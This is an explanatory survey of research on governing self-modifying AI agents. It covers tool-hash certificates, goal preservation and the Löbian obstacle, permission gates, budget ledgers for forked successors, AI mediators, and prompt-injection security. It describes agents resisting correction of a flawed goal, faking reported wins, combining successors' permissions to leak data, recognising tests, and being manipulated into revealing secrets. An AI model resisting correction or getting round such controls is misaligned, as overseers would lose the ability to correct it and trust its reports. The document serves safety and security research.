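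*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) calls one form of self-modification *silent capability escalation*. For example, an agent certified to write code and run tests might add a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its certificate remains valid because ordinary certificates identify the holder of a key and don't cover the holder's tools. Many systems also check permissions only when they grant them.

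Zhou proposes putting a hash of the agent's complete list of tools into its certificate. Each entry in the list gives a tool's name, version and permissions, and a hash of its code. When the agent requests access, the verifier hashes the current list and refuses if the result differs from the hash in the certificate. The agent then needs a new authorisation from a person or an organisation. In the basic version, verification takes about 97 microseconds, so a system can repeat it at every request.

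The certificate covers only part of what can change. For a closed-source tool, the hash covers only the public description, so the tool's maker can change what the tool does without changing the hash. The certificate also names the model, but a secretly retrained model can keep the same name, and detecting the retraining requires hardware attestation or rerunning recorded work. Zhou leaves out memories and preferences because they change with every conversation.

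A certificate could instead contain a hash of everything, including the weights. But every update would then invalidate it, even one that only made the agent faster or more cautious. People who want to deal with an agent that keeps learning need some other reason to rely on it.

### Which agents keep their goals

The agent itself might protect its goal. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any intelligent system would do so, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions also pursue it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalized this argument and found that it holds only for agents that anticipate the effects of modifying themselves and evaluate the resulting future by their current goal.

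At each step, an agent in the model chooses an action in the world and the goal it will have at the next step. A goal is a *utility function*, which gives every situation a score between 0 and 1. The agent maximizes the total of its future scores, with later scores counting for less.

In their example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface, and its score depends on whether it makes legal moves and wins. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that each step counts 90% as much as the one before, so a constant score of s per step adds up to 10s. The agent now averages 0.6 per step. After the change, its utility would no longer depend on chess, and it would average 0.1 by the original utility function. The table uses these illustrative numbers to show how three kinds of agent would evaluate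 the change.

| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Keep the goal | Change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its current goal, assuming that it will go on playing as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its current goal, taking into account how the changed agent would play | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command to modify itself. The ignorant agent is indifferent to modification, so it may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal.

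Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by its original goal, along the course of events that actually occurs. The proof goes one step at a time. A new policy that would do worse in some possible situation lowers the agent's expected score, so the agent doesn't choose it. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as a rewrite that makes the same decisions faster. The theorem covers all optimal policies, whereas an earlier one by Bill Hibbard showed only that at least one optimal policy involves no self-modification.

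The theorem has limits. It assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. The agent might also keep its utility function but tamper with the chess program so that the program reports wins that never happened. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that if an agent improves itself according to an imperfect measure of its objective, its true performance can fall even though its goal stays the same.

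A realistic agent may also be too loyal to its goal. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, the agent will resist correction. If they meant it to learn better values over time, it will want to stop the learning, because it would judge its later values to be worse by its present ones.

The theorem assumes that the world's responses don't depend on the modification itself, so it doesn't rule out changing a goal to keep a promise. A commitment works because somebody sees it and responds. The supplier serves its original goal better by changing it, since the buyer then orders more. So a realistic agent would keep its goal when nobody could see a change, but might give it up when a counterpart could. Afterwards it would evaluate the future by its new goal and have no reason to change back. This tendency to preserve its current goal makes the agent hard to correct, but it would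 also make the promise durable, at least until the agent's owner intervened.

Everitt and colleagues study ideal agents that maximize an explicit function. Developers don't build language models this way, so a counterpart can't use the theorem to determine which kind of agent it is dealing with.

### Trusting a successor

A realistic agent has to predict what its next version will do, but it can't predict every action of a more capable version. If it could, it would hardly need the new version. Instead, the agent must be able to trust that its future self will use its intelligence to pursue the agent's goals, without knowing exactly how. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this *Vingean reflection*, a term it takes from Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Fallenstein and Soares's paper, presents this as one part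 of keeping self-improving AI aligned with human interests.

Researchers also speak of properties that *tile*. As *Seeking Collaborators* explains, a set of properties tiles if agents that have them will make only modifications that preserve them. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, modelled agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, and found that the most straightforward version fails:

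1. The agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe.
2. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. It can't list the successor's future actions, so it needs a general argument that they will all be safe.
3. The natural argument is that the successor acts only on proofs in T, that whatever T proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be safe.
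4. But T can't prove that whatever it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove.

The agent can therefore approve only actions that it could have proved safe itself, which defeats the purpose of a more capable successor. If T also had an axiom saying that everything the enlarged system proves is true, then by Löb's theorem the system would prove every statement, including false ones, and the agent would approve any action. Researchers call this problem the *Löbian obstacle*. It arises from the same theorem that lets two DupocBots cooperate.

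One way around this problem is to give the successor a weaker proof system. If the agent uses T together with an axiom saying that T's proofs are true, it can approve a successor that uses T alone. But that successor can approve only a successor with a still weaker system. An agent that starts with ten layers of such axioms can therefore have ten generations of approved successors, and the last one cannot approve another this way.

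An agent could also trust its successors without proof that they deserve it. *Embedded Agency* warns that this leads to the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each day it reasons that tomorrow's version will press the button, so it waits, and no version ever presses it.

Other researchers have changed the kind of reasoning the system uses. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed letting a system assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, while remaining very slightly uncertain about what those probabilities are. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) considers this a partial solution that replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. The paper also points out that the obstacle limits self-improvement without making it impossible.

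*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same problem in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. These logics assume that agents know everything that follows from what they know, and know that they know it. The logics become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own knowledge. The paper presents two logics that avoid this.

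The more recent *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* starts from a theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport about *updateless* agents, which follow the plan they would have chosen before making any observations. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it already behaves as it would have committed itself to behave. The theorem assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real agent does. If the agent slightly misjudges which action it will later consider best, self-modification can look better than staying the same, but only by the size of the error. For that apparent advantage to disappear, the error would have to shrink towards zero as the agent learned.

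Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, proposed in 2003, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite was beneficial. In practice, agents modify themselves without such proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, tests each new version of its code and keeps an archive of the successful ones. The Löbian obstacle doesn't stop an agent that relies on tests, but a new version may behave differently outside them.

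### Letting the agent change but not its permissions

Even if an agent can't guarantee what its next version will do, someone else can limit what any version is able to do. *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) defines an agent's identity by its permissions instead of its program. The operator writes a document stating the agent's task, its prohibitions and the upper limit on its permissions, and the system publishes a hash of the document. The document leaves out the agent's weights, memory, skills and tools, so the hash stays the same however much these change. Anyone can recompute the hash when the agent starts.

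Every action goes through a gate that the agent can't edit. The gate checks what an action would do, so renaming a forbidden command doesn't help. The agent can tighten its own limits, but it needs the operator's signature to loosen them.

Qin and colleagues prove that the probability of the agent ever exceeding its limits is at most the sum of three others:

- the probability that the gate misjudges what an action does;
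- the probability that the gate's software has a hole;
- the probability that somebody substitutes a different document with the same hash.

The agent's learning doesn't appear in this sum. An agent that has learned something completely wrong may propose more forbidden actions, but it can't carry out more of them.

The gate must also check combinations of actions. An agent may be allowed to read a secret and to send messages, but sending a message after reading the secret can leak it. The gate can block this if it tracks where the data goes, but not if it only checks whether each command is permitted.

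Qin and colleagues' design thus requires trusting the gate, which doesn't learn, instead of an agent that keeps learning. Its security depends on how well the gate judges the effects of actions. In a test with 32 attacks, a filter based on names allowed 75% of them, while a monitor that followed each action as it ran allowed none. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved this problem for arbitrary commands and scripts.

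This approach leaves the agent freer than Zhou's certificates do, since under those any new tool cuts off access until somebody approves it. Here the agent can add as many tools as it likes, because each action must still pass the gate. Eisenach and colleagues similarly let agents write their own tools, and each tool can use only permissions that its author already has. When a person approves a build file in their system, the approval is a hash of exactly what the person read, so any later edit cancels it.

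### One budget and two successors

Checking each version of an agent separately isn't enough, because an agent can have several successors at once. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give the example of an agent that is authorised to spend up to 100 units and run one payment process. It produces two successors, each with a harmless code change. A check finds that each stays within the original limits, so each receives the original authorisation. Together they can spend 200 units and run two payment processes, although nobody has broken a rule.

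Zhu and Wang describe six cases in which every individual check succeeds and the outcome is still wrong.

| Case | What the individual check finds | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Copied budget | Each successor is within the old limit | Together they exceed it |
| Combined permissions | One successor may read confidential data, the other may send messages outside | Together they can send confidential data outside |
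| Late descendant | A version that was offline presents a credential that used to be valid | Somebody has since revoked the ancestor it came from |
| Overlapping versions | The new version has started correctly | A crash has delayed the shutdown of the old one, so both can act |
| Restored version | The files and the authorisation match an earlier version | A spent budget or a revoked permission comes back |
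| Self-approval | Reviewers with different names have approved the new version | The agent under review controls all of them |

Their solution depends on *generations*. A generation is one authorised lifetime of an agent. It is not the same as the code it runs, since the same code can start twice or return after a rollback. Each generation gets a new number and has a single parent. A ledger outside the agents' control records what each generation may do and how much it has spent, and a *broker* checks every action against the ledger before it takes effect.

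### The rules of succession

Before a new generation of an agent replaces the old one, it waits without any authority while independent reviewers examine it. The ledger then reserves the old generation's remaining budget, and the old generation can't start any new spending. Next, a single transaction shuts off the old generation and activates the new one. If the old generation has spent 90 of its 100 units, the new one gets at most 10.

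A fork also takes a single transaction, which shuts off the parent and activates all its children. The children's budgets can't add up to more than the parent had left. A parent with 75 units left could give its two children 45 and 30, but not 75 each. In the prototype, a permission for a particular kind of action can go to only one child. The broker also checks the complete action, including which data goes where, against the permissions of a single generation, so two children can't each hold half a permission and combine them.

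Every generation carries a mark from each of its ancestors. Revoking an ancestor puts its mark on a permanent list, and the broker refuses any generation that carries a listed mark. Nobody has to find or notify the descendants, and even one that has been offline for a month is refused at its next action. When a generation is replaced in the ordinary way, its mark isn't listed, so its successor keeps its authority.

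After a revocation, an agent's code can be used again only with a new grant from an independent source. The ledger issues this grant only when no generation in the population is active. A permanent ceiling still limits how much authority the population can have at one time.

Rolling an agent back restores its old code but not its old authority. The restored version counts as a new generation, with a new number and new approvals, and it gets at most the authority the current generation has left. If an agent has used 90 of its 100 units, returning to a version from before it used any still leaves it with only 10.

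### What the proofs need

The proof that budgets never grow is a matter of bookkeeping. Let S be everything that an agent and its descendants have spent, and let b₁, b₂ and so on be the remaining budgets of the active generations. The protocol maintains

S + b₁ + b₂ + … ≤ 100.

When a generation spends 5 units, S rises by 5 and its own budget falls by 5, so the sum stays the same. Replacements, forks and rollbacks leave S unchanged and can only reduce the total of the budgets. The inequality holds at the start, so it also holds after every permitted step.

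Zhu and Wang prove six theorems in this way. The active generations never exceed the original grant or the population's ceiling. Forks don't create authority. Revocation reaches every descendant. An old generation and its successor never have the same authority at the same time. Restored code doesn't recover its old authority. No agent can activate itself using only approvals from reviewers it controls.

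The theorems rest on ten assumptions, some of them demanding. Every action that matters must go through the broker. If an agent has a bank password that the broker has no record of, the theorems don't cover what the agent does with it. The system's descriptions of actions must include everything relevant. The ledger must record every generation's parent, carry out each transaction completely or not at all, and never itself return to an earlier state. The list of who controls which reviewer must also be correct, because the system would not detect a secret arrangement between an agent's owner and a reviewer.

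### Testing the protocol

Zhu and Wang wrote 32 test cases, of which the protocol should allow 14 and deny 18. In 24 cases, one of six parts of an agent changes, such as its code, model or memory policy. For each part, the change either leaves the agent's powers as they were, narrows them, expands them or weakens the controls. The other eight cases involve replacements, forks, revocations, rollbacks and similar events.

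The researchers ran each of the 32 cases through two interfaces, one using direct calls and the other using messages, and the protocol made the expected decision every time. Both interfaces use the same ledger, so the second set of 32 runs mainly shows that the result doesn't depend on how a request arrives.

They also compared the protocol with simplified versions of four other approaches.

| Approach | Correct decisions out of 32 |
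|---|---|
| Keep the authorisation as long as the session continues | 14 |
| Require a new authorisation after any change | 18 |
| Revoke credentials along the chain of delegation | 23 |
| Check each new version against its parent's limits | 29 |
| Zhu and Wang's protocol | 32 |

The approach at the top allows everything, and the one below it denies everything. Checking each version separately scores almost perfectly, but only because most of the cases change a single agent. It misses three of the six attacks on succession, including the copied budget.

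Zhu and Wang tested crash recovery by interrupting a replacement at 16 points. The system recovered to the state before the replacement 12 times and to the state after it four times, always with exactly one generation active. A separately written checker accepted all 64 records of the original runs and rejected 28 falsified records, in which the researchers had changed a fact and recomputed the surrounding hashes.

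They then connected the protocol to two public systems for self-modifying agents, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In OurArk, an agent produced a descendant that inherited 176 files, 162 of them with changed content. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers used the system's own editing tool to make one change they had written themselves, but didn't run its full self-improvement process. In both systems, the broker allowed an action by the descendant and refused the same action by its predecessor. With each descendant, the broker again made the expected decisions in all 32 cases.

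These tests show that the software follows its rules, and the comparison shows why the rules are needed. Neither shows how often real agents would run into such cases, or whether the six cases are the only ones. The prototype doesn't verify digital signatures, so a real deployment would need a way to verify who is making each request. It also has no rule for merging two branches into one agent, although programmers routinely merge branches of ordinary code.

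### What a ledger cannot check

Eisenach and colleagues limit budgets in a similar way. A parent lends part of its budget to its children instead of giving each a copy, and a computer-checked proof covers a single round of loans. Zhou's certificates detect when an agent's tools have changed, and Qin and colleagues' gate limits what an agent can do after it has learned something new. Neither design by itself divides one budget among several successors or stops a restored version from reusing an old budget. Zhu and Wang see such methods as compatible with theirs. For example, the reviewers' evidence could include a check of a new version's tools.

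Suppose Bobble promises Alice that it has changed its assistant's goal so that the assistant now prefers to invest honestly. If neither Bobble nor the assistant controls the ledger or the reviewers, Alice can verify much of this promise. The transaction that activated the new assistant also shut off the old one. Saved copies of the old one may still exist, but they can't access her money, and Bobble can't reactivate one without new approvals.

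Alice still doesn't know whether the new assistant is honest. Zhu and Wang state that their protocol doesn't establish whether a modified program behaves like the original, or whether the reviewers judged it correctly. The prototype records only a reviewer's approval of a particular version and a hash of the evidence. The reviewers have to rely on tests, which the assistant may recognise, or on what they can learn from its weights. If the assistant has permission to invest 100 units, the ledger won't prevent it from investing all 100 in a fraud.

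A ledger can divide an agent's budget between two successors, but it can't divide what the agent knew. If the agent read Alice's bank statements before the fork, both successors remember them, even if only one has permission to read her account, and revoking that permission later doesn't make either of them forget.

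## Could people do the same through a trusted intermediary?

People who don't trust each other have long made deals through lawyers, notaries and escrow services. A sceptic could therefore argue that AI agents add convenience and nothing else:

1. Whatever agents achieve by inspecting, simulating or binding each other, a mediator could achieve by collecting the parties' inputs and acting by a fixed rule.
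2. If the parties can't find an honest mediator, secure computation or trusted hardware can take its place.
3. People can delegate to programs, so any protocol that is open to programs is open to people too.

If all three premises hold, agents make deals faster and cheaper, but they don't enlarge the set of achievable outcomes.

### What a mediator can achieve

In 2006 Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied mediators that act for any player who asks them to, while the other players remain free to act for themselves. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call handing over the decision "committing". In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator can follow a simple rule. If both players commit, it cooperates for both, and if only one commits, it defects for that player. With the usual payoffs, the game becomes:

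| | Cooperate | Defect | Commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Commit** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Committing always gives a higher payoff than cooperating directly. It gives the same payoff as defecting if the other player acts alone, and a higher one if the other player commits. So two people can get 3 each in a game they play only once, the same result as two programs that recognise their own copies.

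The mediator can also toss the coin in the game where each player can fight or give way. If one player refuses to take part, the mediator can fight on behalf of the other. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that every symmetric game has a mediator for which it is an equilibrium for all players to let it act for them, and their total payoff is then as high as possible. The players only have to tell this mediator that they want it to act for them.

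The rule has to give everyone a reason to take part. Ivanov and colleagues trained mediators by trial and error alongside the agents they served. When they trained a mediator only to maximize total payoff, agents sometimes refused to commit, because the mediator's plan didn't suit them or because they could exploit agents that had.

In two-player games with publicly known payoffs, a trusted mediator gives people the same range of outcomes as joint simulation or the commitment devices of Kalai and colleagues. The mediator can run any lottery over the outcomes and, if a player refuses to take part, hold that player to the minimax payoff.

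A mediator can also keep secrets. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) gives the example of Goethe, who in 1797 left his minimum price for a poem with his lawyer in a sealed note and told the publisher Vieweg to make an offer. If the offer was below that price, there would be no deal. Otherwise, Vieweg would pay only the price in the note. This gave Vieweg no reason to offer less than the poem was worth to him. But the lawyer hinted at the price to Vieweg, who offered exactly that amount.

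### Replacing the mediator with a protocol

Goethe could have used cryptography instead of a lawyer. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* shows that a seller can commit to a secret pricing rule and use zero-knowledge proofs to prove that the rule is fair to buyers and that the result follows from it.

Secure computation does the same for tasks in which several parties have secrets. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, describe two companies that want to know how many age groups they both sell to, without disclosing which ones. Each company writes its list as five bits, such as 11000 for the two youngest groups. They then proceed as follows:

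1. The first company builds a small network of logical operations that compares the lists and counts the matches. It encrypts the network, with two keys for each input bit, as in a one-time program.
2. It sends the encrypted network and the keys for its own bits.
3. The second company gets the keys for its own bits through *oblivious transfer*, a protocol in which the receiver obtains one of two keys and the sender doesn't learn which.
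4. The second company runs the network, and the first company helps it decrypt the count.

If the second company's list is 01100, it learns that there is one match. It could then hang up without telling the first company. This is the main limit of secure computation when most parties may be dishonest, and it makes even a coin toss difficult. Suppose Alice sees the result of the telephone coin toss before Bob does, and Bob tosses a new coin on his own if she hangs up. Alice wins the first toss half the time. Otherwise she hangs up and wins half of Bob's new tosses, so her chance of winning is 3/4.

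The parties could agree that whoever hangs up loses, but this works only if everyone knows which result each party wants. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties cannot completely solve the problem. In any coin-tossing protocol with r rounds, one party can bias the result by an amount at least proportional to 1/r. Later researchers showed that complete fairness is possible for some other tasks, including comparing two numbers from a limited range. If most parties are honest, the remaining ones can finish without the one that quit. Otherwise, requiring a deposit can make quitting expensive.

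A protocol that only computes an answer also can't make anyone act on it. Two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma could jointly compute the advice "cooperate", and both would still defect. To replace a mediator that acts for the players, the protocol needs control over the action itself. For example, the players could put their money into a smart contract or under a signing key split between them.

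A mediator may be worth avoiding even where it would achieve the same outcome. ARIA wants agents to make contracts without intermediaries, because a platform that handles everyone's deals would control the rules and fees and could see everything.

### What people cannot show a mediator

A mediator can act only on what it knows. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) explains the *revelation principle*, under which players can reach any outcome available through a mediator by telling it everything they know and then following its advice. But players can also lie, so the mediator's rule has to make honesty worthwhile, which is sometimes impossible.

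Suppose Alice wants to hire a human broker to invest her $100,000. Of all brokers, 70% would never steal and 30% always would, and only the brokers know which kind they are. As before, an honest broker earns Alice $25,000 and a thief costs her $100,000. Trusting a random broker would therefore lose her $12,500 on average (0.7 × $25,000 − 0.3 × $100,000 = −$12,500), so she keeps her money.

A mediator can't help Alice by interviewing the brokers. Honest brokers and thieves both want Alice's money, so both will give whatever answers are most likely to get it. The mediator would recommend thieves as often as honest brokers, so Alice would ignore its advice.

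If the brokers are AI agents, the mediator can simulate each one and recommend only those that don't steal. If the simulations are faithful, Alice now gains 0.7 × $25,000 = $17,500 on average, and every honest broker gets a client. No rule based on the brokers' own reports achieves this.

*Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) distinguishes between weak mediators, which have to accept what players report about themselves, and strong ones, which can verify it. The sceptic's claim is true of strong mediators. But a mediator between people can't be strong, because people can show it their documents and past conduct but not what they will do next year.

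The sceptic can reply that people have other ways to solve Alice's problem. A large enough deposit would deter a self-interested thief if Alice could reliably detect thefts. The mediator could also invest the money itself, if it knew how. So being able to run the brokers makes new outcomes possible only when the mediator can't invest the money and either the brokers can't afford a large enough deposit or thefts are hard to detect.

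Simulating an agent also reveals only what is in the agent. If a supplier doesn't tell its agent the true cost of the goods, simulating the agent won't reveal it.

### Questions without an exact formula

Secure computation requires the task to be written as an exact function of the inputs. This is easy for finding the higher offer, but not for judging whether an invention is worth buying.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) gives an example in which two parties have confidential lists of suspicious bank accounts and want to know which kinds of fraud appear on both. One list describes a customer who makes deposits just under $10,000, and the other describes an account with deposits split to stay below a threshold. These are the same trick, but a standard protocol for comparing private lists would find no match, because it looks for identical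 or nearly identical entries.

A language model can detect the resemblance, and with fixed weights and a fixed seed it is an exact function. The general theorems therefore apply to it, so two parties could run it on their combined secrets without a mediator or trusted hardware.

The difficulty is speed. Duddu and He cite a system that takes about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, and another that takes about eight. At five minutes per token, a 1,000-token answer would take about three and a half days. Running a model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) typically slows it down by less than 7%, but the parties then have to trust the hardware.

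Secure computation can therefore replace a mediator who exercises judgement only if the function it computes is an AI model. The sceptic's claim is still mathematically correct, but it does not show that people could do the same without AI.

### A language model as the intermediary

Shumailov and colleagues propose using a language model as the trusted third party. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, the permitted inputs and the permitted outputs. To find out which of two people is richer, for example, the model would receive two whole numbers and could answer only "first" or "second". Cryptography already solves that problem cheaply, so their main examples are tasks that nobody can easily write as a formula:

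- Research groups submit descriptions of their current projects and learn only whether they are competing.
- A regulator learns whether a company stores customers' data unsafely, without seeing the company's code or databases.
- A landlord learns whether a tenant has seriously damaged the premises, without watching the camera recordings.
- A user learns whether secret code running in a TEE does anything the user objects to.

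The model must meet three conditions. It must keep nothing from one session to the next. Information must flow only along routes that the parties have fixed in advance and can verify. The model must also be good enough at the task and do it as the parties expect. Shumailov and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing technology only partly met these conditions.

They argue that people who use the model instead of a human intermediary have to trust its ability and the limits placed on it, rather than a person's honesty.

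The limits on the output don't protect against dishonest inputs. A research group could submit one invented project at a time and learn from each answer whether its rivals are working on that idea. A human mediator would have the same weakness.

Outsiders can't fully check which model is running unless its weights are public, but public weights let an attacker test inputs on a private copy until one deceives it.

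The model's answer may be wrong, and nobody can prove in general that it is right, because an imprecise request doesn't correspond to one exact function. In a small test, Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, to check three-colourings of 1,000 random networks, and it was right only 35% of the time. Newer models are much better. The researchers also noticed that Gemini more often succeeded in writing a correct program to do the checking. An intermediary can therefore leave the exact parts of a task to ordinary code and use the model only where the task needs judgement.

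Duddu and He built a version of this idea on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Hardware protection alone wasn't enough, because users could get the models to reveal secrets in their answers. The researchers trained the models to resist such requests and had another model, Qwen3-8B, check every answer and rewrite any that revealed secrets. The table shows how often answers contained a secret verbatim, across three models and three tasks.

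| Type of request | Without defences | With both defences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 0–21% | 0–4% |
| Questions optimized to extract secrets | 49–100% | 0–4% |
| Requests to describe or spell out a secret | 15–100% | 1–5% |

This is a large improvement, but a 5% leak rate is far from a cryptographic guarantee. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker with 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The measured rate of paraphrased leaks was similarly low, but Qwen3-8B was again the judge, so it may have missed the same leaks as the checker.

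### When a person delegates to a program

People can also delegate to programs. The players who submit programs in van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge's *Program Equilibrium* may well be people, and *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* studies players who choose instructions for representatives who play for them. Two people could write DupocBots or pay deposits into a smart contract without any AI.

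For other tasks, the program has to exercise judgement. For example, an inventor who wants a buyer to evaluate an invention and then forget it needs a program that can understand the invention, and a program that does this on somebody's behalf is an AI agent. The sceptic is therefore right that people can do whatever agents can do, but for these tasks they have to use agents to do it.

A better reply from the sceptic is that a model that answers one agreed question and shuts down is arguably not a party at all. It bargains for nobody, and the two people who consult it are still people using a mediator. This is a fair description of cases like valuing an invention or comparing lists of suspicious accounts. But the mediator is new, because no earlier intermediary could understand a secret and then prove that it had forgotten it.

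The reply doesn't apply to Alice's brokers, because the mediator learns something useful only if it can run the brokers as programs. A human broker could hand the whole job to a program, but then the mediator would be examining that program, and Alice would be relying on an agent's dispositions instead of a person's.

### Does any protocol require agents?

A protocol that checks only participants' messages can't ensure that they are agents, because a person can secretly run an agent, forward its messages, and pass every test the agent passes. A theorem that agents can do something people can't would therefore have to assume that the people have no AI help, or apply to protocols that use something besides messages, such as remote attestation or the ability to run a participant twice from the same state.

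ARIA also asks whether a game could show that an agent must have performed a particular action. A time limit might make this possible. No unaided person could win a game that gives players ten seconds to read a hundred contracts and explain which is best. But that conclusion rests on an observation about how fast people read, not on a mathematical proof.

A protocol could also exclude people by demanding a runnable copy of each participant, but this would be trivial unless somebody showed that people couldn't reach the same outcome another way. The broker example is a small result of this kind, but it holds only under strong assumptions about deposits, detection and simulation. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a general theorem that a protocol requires agents. ARIA was still inviting applications for its research programme that autumn.

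Researchers have made more progress on defining security for agents. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) studies agents that read emails or web pages containing an attacker's hidden instructions. Its definition compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and safeguards but never obeys such instructions. The agent is *relatively secure* if the attacker can't learn anything from it that the reference agent wouldn't also reveal.

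For example, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker who tricks the agent into sending the calendar gains nothing, because an ordinary request would have worked. If the attacker also gets a password reset code, the agent is insecure, since the reference agent would never send one.

Dongol proves that an agent is secure in this sense if, as soon as it first reads untrusted content, it permanently loses every tool that a hidden instruction could use. The main theorem assumes that each hidden instruction triggers a single action and that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys. Under these assumptions, the theorem holds however the model behaves. A proof assistant checked the theory and the verdicts on 25 example agents.

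The theorem is useful because it assumes little about the model. That also means its guarantee doesn't depend on the model's abilities, so the theorem can't show what agents make possible. It doesn't cover systems of several agents, or agents whose model chooses every action.

*MAGIQ* (2026) covers sessions between agents. It compares its protocol with an ideal trusted party that enforces the agreed policies, and sketches a proof that the two are equally secure. The proof relies on secure signatures and idealised hash functions, which ordinary software can use just as well as AI agents can.

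*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that researchers still lack formal models of AI agents like those for cryptographic protocols. Building them would require a precise language for describing agents' behaviour, a model of what attackers can do, and theorems for combining proofs about single agents into proofs about whole systems.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) raises the deeper difficulty that it is unclear what assumption a security proof for AI agents would start from. A cryptographic proof might assume that nobody can factor large numbers quickly. For Alice's brokers, the natural assumption would be that an agent can't tell a simulation from real work, but current models often can.
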